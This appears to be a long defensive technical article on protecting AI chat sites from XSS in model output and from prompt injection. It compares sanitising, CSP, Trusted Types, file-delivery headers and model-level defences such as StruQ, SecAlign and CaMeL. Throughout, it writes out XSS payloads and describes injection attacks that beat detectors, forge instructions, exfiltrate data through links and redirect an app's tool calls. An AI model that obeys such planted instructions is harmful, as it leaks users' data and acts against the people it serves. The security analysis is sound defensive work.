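Encoding can also fail because a developer overlooks one path through the code. In Open WebUI, the overlooked path handled formulas that crashed KaTeX. OSV's *CVE-2026-70492* dates this fault from version 0.10.0 until 0.11.0.

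### Sanitising a formatted reply

Encoding a whole reply would also disable its headings, tables and bold text. A site that wants to keep them has to sanitise instead. Suppose the supplier's file makes the model include this line in its reply to Ana:

`<b>Total</b> 120 <img src="x" onerror="alert(1)">`

| What chat.example does | HTML that reaches the page | What Ana sees |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts the line unchanged | `<b>Total</b> 120 <img src="x" onerror="alert(1)">` | A bold word, a broken image and an alert box |
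| Encodes it | `&lt;b&gt;Total&lt;/b&gt; 120 &lt;img src=&quot;x&quot; onerror=&quot;alert(1)&quot;&gt;` | The original line, tags included |
| Sanitises it with DOMPurify | `<b>Total</b> 120 <img src="x">` | A bold word and a broken image |
| Sanitises it with the browser's default rules | `<b>Total</b> 120` | A bold word |

The site has to sanitise the HTML after converting it from Markdown. The Markdown link `[Total](javascript:alert(1))` contains no HTML tag, so a sanitiser that ran first would find nothing to remove, and the converter would then create the dangerous link.

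An application should not change HTML after sanitising it. OWASP warns that later edits can easily undo the sanitiser's work, and that a library may alter the string without the developer noticing. Chat pages are prone to this because they often render formulas and diagrams, or highlight program code, as a last step. Open WebUI's Mermaid and KaTeX faults were both in this kind of rendering code.

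Chat sites also tend to display a reply while the model is still writing it. The page then has to sanitise every partial version, because a script in an early version could run before the reply is complete.

Even sanitised HTML can become unsafe if a page reads it back as a string and inserts it into a different element, as MDN's *Element* shows with an example. Browsers interpret the same tags differently depending on what surrounds them, so HTML that was harmless in the first element may contain script in the second. Attacks that exploit this are called mutated XSS. The page can avoid them by sanitising the HTML again at each insertion.

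Sanitisers also need regular updates. OWASP recommends DOMPurify, but says that browsers change and that people keep finding ways past such libraries.

### The browser's own sanitiser

Browsers have begun to offer a built-in alternative to DOMPurify, the Sanitizer API. DOMPurify normally returns a string that the browser must parse again, while the API's main method, `setHTML`, sanitises a string and inserts it in one operation. According to web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*, the API was designed to avoid this double parsing and to make clear which element the HTML is for.

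`setHTML` always removes scripts, embedded frames and event handlers, among other things. According to MDN, it does this even if a developer's custom rules allow them. The default rules are stricter, partly because harmless-looking HTML can still deceive people, for instance by imitating a login box. In an example from Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, the default rules keep a heading but remove the whole image inside it.

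A similarly named method, `setHTMLUnsafe`, can let dangerous elements through, so a developer who picks the wrong one from a list loses the protection.

Firefox was the first browser to ship the standardised Sanitizer API, in version 148 on 24 February 2026. web.dev's *New to the web platform in February* (2026) lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146 and none in Safari. Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* lists only Firefox, probably because it predates Chrome 146. MDN still marks the API's `setHTML` method as unavailable in some widely used browsers, so for now a chat site needs DOMPurify as a fallback and must not insert the reply unsanitised.

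### Safe addresses for links

Encoding doesn't stop link addresses that run scripts, such as those starting with "javascript:", as ChatGPT's citation links showed. OWASP recommends converting each address to its standard form, then accepting it only if it starts with http or https. Without the conversion, a search for "javascript:" could miss a variant that the browser would still run, because browsers ignore capitalization and some invisible characters in the first part of an address.

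React 19 blocks `javascript:` URLs in links and frames, but OWASP says this doesn't replace a site's own check. React's block doesn't account for which other schemes a particular site needs, or whether a link should lead to an outside site.

Even with a safe scheme such as https, a link can open a phishing page, and an image address can carry part of a conversation to the server that hosts the image. Neither attack needs a script to run, so a site that lets a model write image addresses should also restrict which servers images can load from.

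### Making the safe path compulsory

These protections work only if developers remember to apply them everywhere, and Open WebUI's developers did not. Trusted Types, a browser feature, can catch the places developers miss.

A site turns on Trusted Types with the rule `require-trusted-types-for 'script'` in its CSP. The browser then raises an error whenever the page's script passes an ordinary string to a sink. The string must first go through a policy, a function the developer writes, typically to sanitise HTML. MDN's *Trusted Types API* describes a second rule that lists the names of permitted policies, so that other code in the page can't add its own. A reviewer can then read a few policies instead of searching the whole program for unsafe insertions.

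Trusted Types guarantees only that a string went through a policy, which may have done nothing useful. MDN stresses that the browser supplies no sanitising function. MathLive's `createHTML` function, which returned its input unchanged in ChatGPT's October 2026 fault, has the same name as the Trusted Types method for preparing HTML.

The feature also covers only content that scripts insert into a page. No policy runs if the server puts unsafe text in the page before sending it, or if the browser opens an uploaded file as a page.

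web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026) reports that Trusted Types now works in all major browser engines. According to Website Spec, a reference site for web features, Chrome and Edge have had it since 2020, Safari gained it in version 26, and Firefox came last. OWASP's cheat sheet still describes it as a feature of Chromium-based browsers. In an older browser, a few lines of extra code can send strings through the same policies, although the browser won't catch places that skip them.

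`setHTML` needs no policy because it always sanitises. Mozilla suggests allowing it while blocking the older ways of inserting HTML. This is probably the simplest arrangement for a new chat site, though Safari needs a fallback.

### Delivering files safely

When Ana's browser opens quote.html at its own address, the chat page doesn't insert anything, so encoding and sanitising have no effect. The server has to control what the browser does with the file. It could send the supplier's quote with these headers:

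```
Content-Type: text/plain
X-Content-Type-Options: nosniff
Content-Disposition: attachment; filename="quote.html"
Content-Security-Policy: sandbox
```

The first line gives the file a type that can't run script. The second tells the browser not to guess a different type from the contents, and the third tells it to download the file instead of opening it. If the browser did open the file as a page, the last line would give it an opaque origin and block its scripts. Each measure covers a different mistake:

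| Measure | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate domain for uploads | A script in the file doesn't get the chat site's origin | The site's own code brings the file back, as ChatGPT did with a blob and Open WebUI did by relaying files |
| Type fixed by the server | The uploader can't turn a file into a web page | The server takes the type from the file's name, or forgets one kind of upload |
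| `nosniff` | The browser keeps to the declared type | The declared type is already HTML |
| Forced download | The browser saves the file when someone opens its address | The page's script fetches the contents and displays them itself |
| Opaque origin for previews | The preview's script can't use the site's storage or read its pages | The frame also has `allow-same-origin`, or the main page acts on an unchecked message |

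The server should choose each file's content type from a short list. For example, it could serve recognised photo formats as images and everything else, including SVG, as a download.

`nosniff` also helps stop attackers from using uploads to get past a CSP. Many policies allow scripts from the site's own host. If uploads are served from that host, an attacker who can insert a script tag can point it at an uploaded text file, which browsers will often run as script. Browsers won't run the file if the server sends it with `nosniff` and a plain-text type.

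### Rules for the whole page

A CSP can stop a script after the other measures have failed. For the chat page itself, chat.example might use this one:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  script-src 'nonce-RANDOM';
  base-uri 'none';
  connect-src 'self';
  img-src 'self';
  form-action 'self'
```

RANDOM stands for the nonce. The first rule allows only script tags that carry the nonce, so it also blocks inline event handlers and `javascript:` URLs, which can't carry one. The second rule stops an attacker from changing the page's base URL, which could make an approved tag load its script from somewhere else. The remaining rules restrict where the page can send data.

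In 2024, ChatGPT reused its nonce. A less obvious mistake is to have the server add the nonce to every script tag just before it sends the page, because any tag an attacker has already put in the HTML gets the nonce too.

Older policies often list approved hosts instead of using nonces. This allows every script those hosts deliver, including ones the developer doesn't know about, such as the YouTube script in ChatGPT's October 2026 fault. Hosts that distribute public libraries may also still offer an old library that runs code it finds in a page's HTML. A nonce approves a single tag, so an attacker can't choose another script from the same host.

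Website Spec points out that XSS in the browser may need no new script tag, because the attacker can misuse script that the page has already approved. If that script takes a string from the page and runs it as code, even a good nonce doesn't help. Trusted Types is meant for this case.

A Content Security Policy (CSP) can limit outgoing connections, which stops a script from sending a token to an attacker's server in the background or hiding it in an image address. But the policy has to allow connections to chat.example itself, and CSP has no widely supported rule to stop a script from redirecting the whole browser tab to an outside address that contains the stolen data. The user would probably notice the page disappear, but only after the data had been sent.

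OWASP recommends Content Security Policy (CSP) only as an additional layer of defense, because developers easily make mistakes in it. OWASP also opposes using one policy for every application in a company, because old applications break under it, the security team grants exceptions, and the exceptions leave gaps.

### Did CSP fail because a model wrote the code?

McHugh and colleagues claim that CSPs "whitelist AI-generated content as trusted", which would be a different reason to doubt these policies. If the claim were true, a chat site would gain little from the policy above.

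They don't show DeepSeek's policy or test any other, and Embrace The Red, their source for the attack, doesn't describe one. The mechanism also doesn't fit, because a browser checks how a script entered the page, which host it came from and whether its tag has the right nonce, not who wrote it.

DeepSeek's reply contained an iframe with a `javascript:` URL, which counts as inline script. A Content Security Policy (CSP) that forbids inline script blocks such a URL whether a model, a supplier or DeepSeek's own developers wrote it. Since the alert box opened, DeepSeek's page either had no CSP or had one that allowed inline script.

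The other cases support this conclusion. The bank in Positive Security's case had no content security policy (CSP). ChatGPT's policy blocked the injected scripts in both years, until Imperva's researcher bypassed it by reusing the fixed nonce and Goyal bypassed it through YouTube.

It is still unclear why ChatGPT's policy let the script in the 2024 citation link run. But trust in AI-generated content can't be the reason, because the attacker had forged that link.

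Some sites have a CSP that allows scripts written by a model. A preview frame for small games needs such a policy to run them. A server that adds a nonce to every script tag would also approve a model's tags by accident. In both cases, the developer's configuration allows the script and would allow the same script from a person.

McHugh and colleagues' diagram of the attack gives a better explanation. In its fourth step, the web application renders the model's output "without XSS validation". Yet they recommend screening inputs, marking untrusted text for the model, and separating the model's instructions from outside data. They don't mention encoding the output, which is how the bank seems to have fixed its assistant within hours. McHugh and colleagues work for Preamble, which has a patent on defences against prompt injection, and this may have influenced what they recommended.

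### Which measures would have worked?

In this table, "strict CSP" means a policy with fresh nonces, no inline script and no list of approved hosts. Trusted Types counts as a success only if its policy sanitises its input.

| Chain | Would have stopped it | Would only have limited it | Would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, frame in a reply | Encoding or sanitising; Trusted Types; strict CSP, because a script address is inline script | Connection limits, because the script could still read the token | Safe file delivery, because only the model read the file |
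| Bank, event handler in a reply | Encoding or sanitising; Trusted Types; strict CSP, because an event handler is inline script | Connection limits, because a longer payload could act inside the bank's site without loading anything | Safe file delivery, because only the model read the invoice |
| ChatGPT 2024, cited file | Forced download or direct opening from a separate domain; strict CSP, which the blob would have inherited | Connection limits | Encoding, sanitising and Trusted Types, because the page inserted nothing |
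| ChatGPT 2024, citation link | A list of allowed schemes; in principle, strict CSP | Connection limits | Encoding, because the address contained no tag; safe file delivery |
| Open WebUI, uploads opened as pages | Separate domain; type fixed by the server; forced download | Connection limits, if the server sent them with the file | Encoding and sanitising; `nosniff` alone, because the server already labelled the file as HTML; a CSP sent only with the chat page |
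| Open WebUI, Office previews | Sanitising; Trusted Types; strict CSP | Connection limits | Safe file delivery, because the page inserted the converted file itself |
| Open WebUI, frames with both permissions | Opaque origin; strict CSP on the framed file, though it would also disable honest previews | Connection limits | Sanitising replies, because the script was in a separate document |
| ChatGPT 2026, message from a preview | Sanitising the keyboard layout; Trusted Types | Strict CSP, because the attacker could still display false messages; connection limits | A separate origin for the preview, which ChatGPT already had |

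Sanitising would have stopped the attacks that arrived in a reply or a converted document, and safe file delivery would have stopped those in which the browser opened the file directly. A site that accepts uploads and formats replies needs both. ChatGPT's October fault shows that sanitising has to cover third-party libraries too. Checking the sender of the message would have stopped that attack one step earlier.

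A strict CSP would have blocked the script in most rows of the table, provided that the site had a policy and the policy was correct. That doesn't seem to have been true in any of these cases, so the table is consistent with OWASP's advice to treat CSP as a second layer.

The table leaves out web application firewalls. OWASP doesn't recommend them for preventing XSS, and both Positive Security and ferreiraklet got past filters of this kind.

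### What the protections cost

The easiest fix is to encode every reply, but users lose the formatting. A bank's assistant that lists transactions can manage with plain text, or with a few fixed layouts that the page builds itself. A general chat site can't easily give up tables and headings, so it has to sanitise replies and maintain the sanitiser.

The rules determine how much formatting survives. The default rules of `setHTML` would remove images from replies, which many users would consider a fault. A developer can allow images again, but should then restrict the addresses they can load from.

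Opaque origins break some legitimate previews because the browser denies them access to storage. A small game, for example, can't save a high score in localStorage. Adding `allow-same-origin` restores access but also removes the opaque origin's protection if the site serves previews from its own address. Giving each preview its own hostname restores storage safely, but the site then has to run another domain.

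A separate domain for uploaded files needs its own access control, since the browser shouldn't send it the chat site's session cookie. Sites often use a long random address that expires after a few minutes. Anyone who obtains the address before it expires can read the file. Forced downloads are simpler to run but less convenient, because a user who wants to check one figure has to save a stranger's HTML file to their computer. If the user opens the saved file, it can't reach the chat account, but it can still show a fake login page.

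CSP and Trusted Types take the most work to add to an existing site. Mozilla started work on the CSP standard in 2009 and now says that too few sites adopted it, because it requires major changes to existing sites and continuous review by security experts. If a site uses fresh nonces, its server can't send everyone the same stored copy of a page. Trusted Types causes errors in any library that still passes plain strings to a sink, which on a chat site may include the libraries that draw formulas and diagrams.

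Developers can do this work in stages. Browsers can report what a new CSP would have blocked without blocking it. Trusted Types allows a default policy that sanitises any strings the developers have not yet dealt with and records where they came from, but MDN recommends it only during the transition. A small team would probably do best to start with one shared component that sanitises all formatted text, along with fixed file types and forced downloads. These measures don't require redesigning the site, and they would have stopped most of Open WebUI's preview faults outside the frames.

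## Can a model be made to treat file contents as data?

The measures that would have stopped the XSS chains act on a reply after the model has written it. Developers have also tried to stop attacks earlier, by getting the model to read a file without following instructions in it. They often compare the problem to SQL injection, which web developers know how to prevent.

### Why a prepared statement works

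Suppose a site looks up customers' email addresses by name. A careless program builds the database query by joining strings. A name containing a quotation mark can then end the string early, and the database treats the rest of the name as part of the command. The remedy is a prepared statement, also called a parameterised query:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?`

The program sends this template first, and the database works out its structure. The program then sends the name to replace the question mark. Because the database has already determined what the command does, the name can't change that, whatever characters it contains.

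In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) trace the problem back to payphones. Callers once got free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the handset, because the same line carried both voice and control signals. Phone companies eventually fixed this by separating the two.

A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. The site's instructions, Ana's question and the text of quote.html reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

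Chat sites add markers to the sequence to show where each message begins and what role its author has. Some hardware, such as ARM processors, can similarly tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags. But a model only learns from examples to give marked text more or less weight, and nothing enforces that weighting.

Preventing the file from influencing the output would not help, because a summary has to depend on the file. Users also sometimes want the model to follow instructions in a document, such as a form that explains how to fill it in. The model therefore has to judge which instructions in a file to follow, a judgment that a database doesn't need to make when it stores a customer's name.

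### Filters that look for injections

The simplest defence to add is a detector, usually a small language model trained to tell ordinary text from known injections. It reads the file before the main model does and blocks anything suspicious.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including four detectors, against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attack to get past it. In the search-based version, a program proposed many injections, scored the results, and had a language model rewrite the best ones. Over 90% of these attacks got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. PIGuard did best, but 71% of the attacks still got past it.

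One successful injection was a note saying that company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. The note looks like an ordinary office memo, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also block many real memos.

The search program could see each detector's confidence score, which an attacker on a chat site normally couldn't. But the study also included a competition with more than 500 people, who had less feedback but found hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

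MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material, so MELON flags it. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the program had no information about this check. When given full details of it, the program soon wrote injections that told any system only summarising the text to ignore them, and success rose to 95%.

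### Ranking instructions by source

A model can also learn whose instructions to follow when they conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares an ordinary model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes that the site's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything in a file or a tool's output.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the 2024 work trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instructions. The 2026 paper proposes five levels, with heavier penalties for more serious violations.

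This training is difficult because a model can score well by refusing too much, or fail a test because it misunderstood the task. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) is a set of training tasks from OpenAI designed to avoid both problems. Training GPT-5-Mini on these tasks, with new attacks generated during training, raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also reached the top score on an internal prompt-injection test, but that test used a fixed set of attacks.

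The ranking works only if the labels are correct. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) describes a function that lets outside apps in ChatGPT add messages to the conversation. The function accepted two undocumented settings, one that gave the app's message the same rank as OpenAI's own instructions and one that hid the message from the user. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to give privileged text more influence makes such errors worse. The forged assistant messages in Imperva's attack on ChatGPT relied on a similar mistake, although there the web page, rather than the model, acted on the false label.

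### Marking the untrusted text

StruQ comes closest to imitating a prepared statement inside the prompt. Before the prompt reaches the model, a program puts the instruction and the data in separate parts, divided by reserved tokens. It also removes those tokens from the data, so nothing in a file can falsely mark the end of the data part. Chen and colleagues then trained the model on examples with extra instructions in the data part, in which the correct response was to ignore them.

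Manually written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against StruQ. StruQ did worse against GCG, an automated method that uses the model's internal calculations to find effective strings of characters. On a Llama model, it reduced GCG's success rate from 97% to 58%.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a later method from some of the same researchers, trains the model on both a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose *x* is a prompt containing an injection, *y*₁ is the answer to the user's request, and *y*₂ is the answer to the injected one. StruQ minimises −log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*), which makes *y*₁ more likely. But a model can produce a vast number of different answers, so making *y*₁ more likely does little to rule out *y*₂. SecAlign therefore trains the model to prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂. Against models trained this way, simple attacks never succeeded, and optimised ones like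 GCG mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the original success rates for both methods came mainly from testing one injected command, to print the word "Hacked". Repeating the GCG attack with other tests gave results that differed significantly from the published ones.

Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a later model built with an improved version of the method. They also tested two defences that change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks part of the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted content, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

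| Defence | Attacks that succeeded in simpler tests | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As few as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | As few as 1% | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Under 2% of manual attacks | All cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Against StruQ, the attacks usually imitated the site's own instructions. One included a claim that the system reading the answers expected a "validation token" on the first line, and gave the attacker's chosen word as that token. The filter had removed the reserved tokens, but an ordinary English sentence could still read like one of the site's instructions.

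### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, leaves the model as it is and limits what untrusted text can affect. It uses one model to plan and another to read. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to email the total in quote.html to her manager:

1. The planning model sees Ana's request but not the file. It writes a short program that gets the total from the file and sends it to her manager.
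2. The reading model sees the file and returns the total. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out the steps and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks it against a policy, for example that figures from this file may go only to people Ana named.

If the file contains an instruction to send the figures to somebody else, the reading model may follow it and return an address instead of a total. Ana's manager then gets a strange email, but the file can't change the recipient or add a step. Like the template of a prepared statement, the program was fixed before any model read the file.

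McHugh and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, while an undefended system solved 84%. The design doesn't suit some tasks. If Ana asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, the planning model can't write the steps because it doesn't see the email.

CaMeL's guarantees cover the flow of control and data, but its designers acknowledge that some indirect leaks, called side channels, remain. For instance, an outsider can sometimes infer a private value from how many times a program repeats a step. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues attacked, but rewording an injection shouldn't help an attacker change CaMeL's plan, because the planning model never sees the injected text.

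### Seven models on TicketOracle

Many sites have none of these designs and rely on their chosen model's own resistance. Tests on TicketOracle, a concert-ticket site that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built, show how much that resistance varied between models in April 2026. The attacks were attempts to make the site's server fetch forbidden addresses and did not test XSS.

In four of the tests, the attacker typed the request into the chat. In the fifth, the assistant read it in a planted concert review, which is the closest to an uploaded file. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts:

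| Model | Probe a port | Leak user records | Delete a user | Request with no visible reply | Planted review, basic prompt | Planted review, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
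| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen and DeepSeek obeyed almost every request typed into the chat but never followed the instructions in the review. GPT-oss refused to leak user records when asked directly, yet followed the review's instructions half the time. A developer who tested a model only by typing attacks into the chat could therefore misjudge how it would treat a file.

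The strict prompt listed the addresses the model could fetch and told it to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attack on all seven models, but with the planted review, Llama's failures rose from six to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the strict prompt "amplified" the attack for this model. But they changed the review for this test, adding a false notice that the list now included the forbidden address, so the stronger attack may explain the increase.

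The list of addresses was in the prompt, so the model had to enforce it. If the program that fetches pages had checked the same list, the false notice would have had no effect.

### Injection rates in 2026

Opus 4.6's perfect record on TicketOracle did not hold in harder tests. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The ten attempts per test on TicketOracle were too few to show the effect of repeating an attack this many times.

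Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios in which the model operated a browser. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

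Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. Real attackers don't choose at random, and they can keep testing variations in their own accounts before sending a file to anyone.

In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a set of attacks on AI agents doing office work, reports successes against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from such findings, but its tests involve long tasks with many documents, where a model has more chances to fail.

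### A name repeated correctly

Suppose a model became perfect at ignoring instructions in files. A customer asks a bank's assistant for the name of the payee on an invoice, and the name in the file is:

`Miller <img src="x" onerror="alert(1)">`

The correct answer is this name, character for character. A model that gives it has followed only the customer's instructions, but the alert box still opens if the page inserts the reply as HTML.

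None of the model-level defences is designed to prevent this. An injection detector looks for instructions, and the name contains none. Ranking instructions by priority doesn't help, because only the customer has given any. The tests of StruQ and SecAlign count an attack as successful only if the model obeys the injected instruction. They would therefore count this reply as a success for the defence, and a model could get a perfect score even if every such reply ran a script.

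CaMeL would not help either. The planning model would write a program to find and display the name, and the interpreter would treat the name as data, but the page would then run it as code.

Prepared statements have the same limit. A site can use them for every query, store Miller's name safely and retrieve it unchanged, and still have a stored XSS fault if the page doesn't encode the name. So even an exact equivalent for language models wouldn't fix this fault.

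Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest telling the model in the prompt not to produce HTML or JavaScript. A model that followed this rule would have to change the name or leave part of it out, so the customer would get a wrong answer. On a general chat site, the rule would also stop the model from helping anyone write a web page. Output encoding avoids both problems because it displays the exact name without running any code in it.

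The attack on the business-management site worked in nearly this way. The DeepSeek and bank attacks, however, needed the model to follow injected instructions, so a more resistant model would have made them less likely to work. But the pages would still have been unsafe whenever a name contained an HTML tag.

### Once the page is safe

Even if the page encodes or sanitises every reply, an injected instruction can still change what the reply says. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) hid instructions in the HTML of about 140 web pages and asked two small models to summarise them. The instructions changed 29% of the summaries from Llama 4 Scout and 16% of those from Gemma 9B. One summary was written in the voice of a pirate. An attacker could use the same method to make a model misreport the price in a supplier's quote, and encoding the reply would not correct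 it.

A careful text extractor would have removed many of these instructions, because 44 of the 63 that worked were in comments, page descriptions or script tags, which a browser doesn't display as text. The other 19 were in transparent text, which an extractor could easily keep, just as it could keep the white text in the bank's invoice.

An injection can also leak data through a valid link. Chen and colleagues describe an attack on the AI assistant in Slack, the workplace messaging service. The attacker posts an instruction in a public channel. When a coworker asks the assistant about a secret from a private channel, the assistant finds both the secret and the attacker's instruction, and replies with a link whose address contains the secret. If the coworker clicks it, the attacker's server receives the secret.

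The risk is greatest when the model can take actions. In one of Wang and colleagues' attacks, a malicious ChatGPT app added a hidden instruction to replace Tokyo with Osaka in hotel searches. When the user later asked for a hotel in Tokyo, ChatGPT sent the wrong city to a legitimate booking app. The booking app had no flaw to fix, because it received a valid request from the user's chosen assistant.

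Better resistance to injection directly reduces the harm here, even if it is imperfect. David C nevertheless advises developers to assume that the model can be confused, and to limit its actions with ordinary code. An attacker who controls the model can do only what its tools allow. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each task a temporary agent with only the data it needs, and deleting the agent afterwards. An instruction hidden in one file then can't affect the next task.

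David C also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the assistant on chat.example could summarise the supplier's quote but could not send email from Ana's account after reading the quote.

The rule is awkward when Ana wants the assistant to act on the file, for example by adding the payee from an invoice. The site could let the assistant propose the payee, then ask Ana to confirm it. The confirmation should show the name and account number the site is about to save, as plain text and outside the model's reply, so that the model can't describe one payee while adding another.
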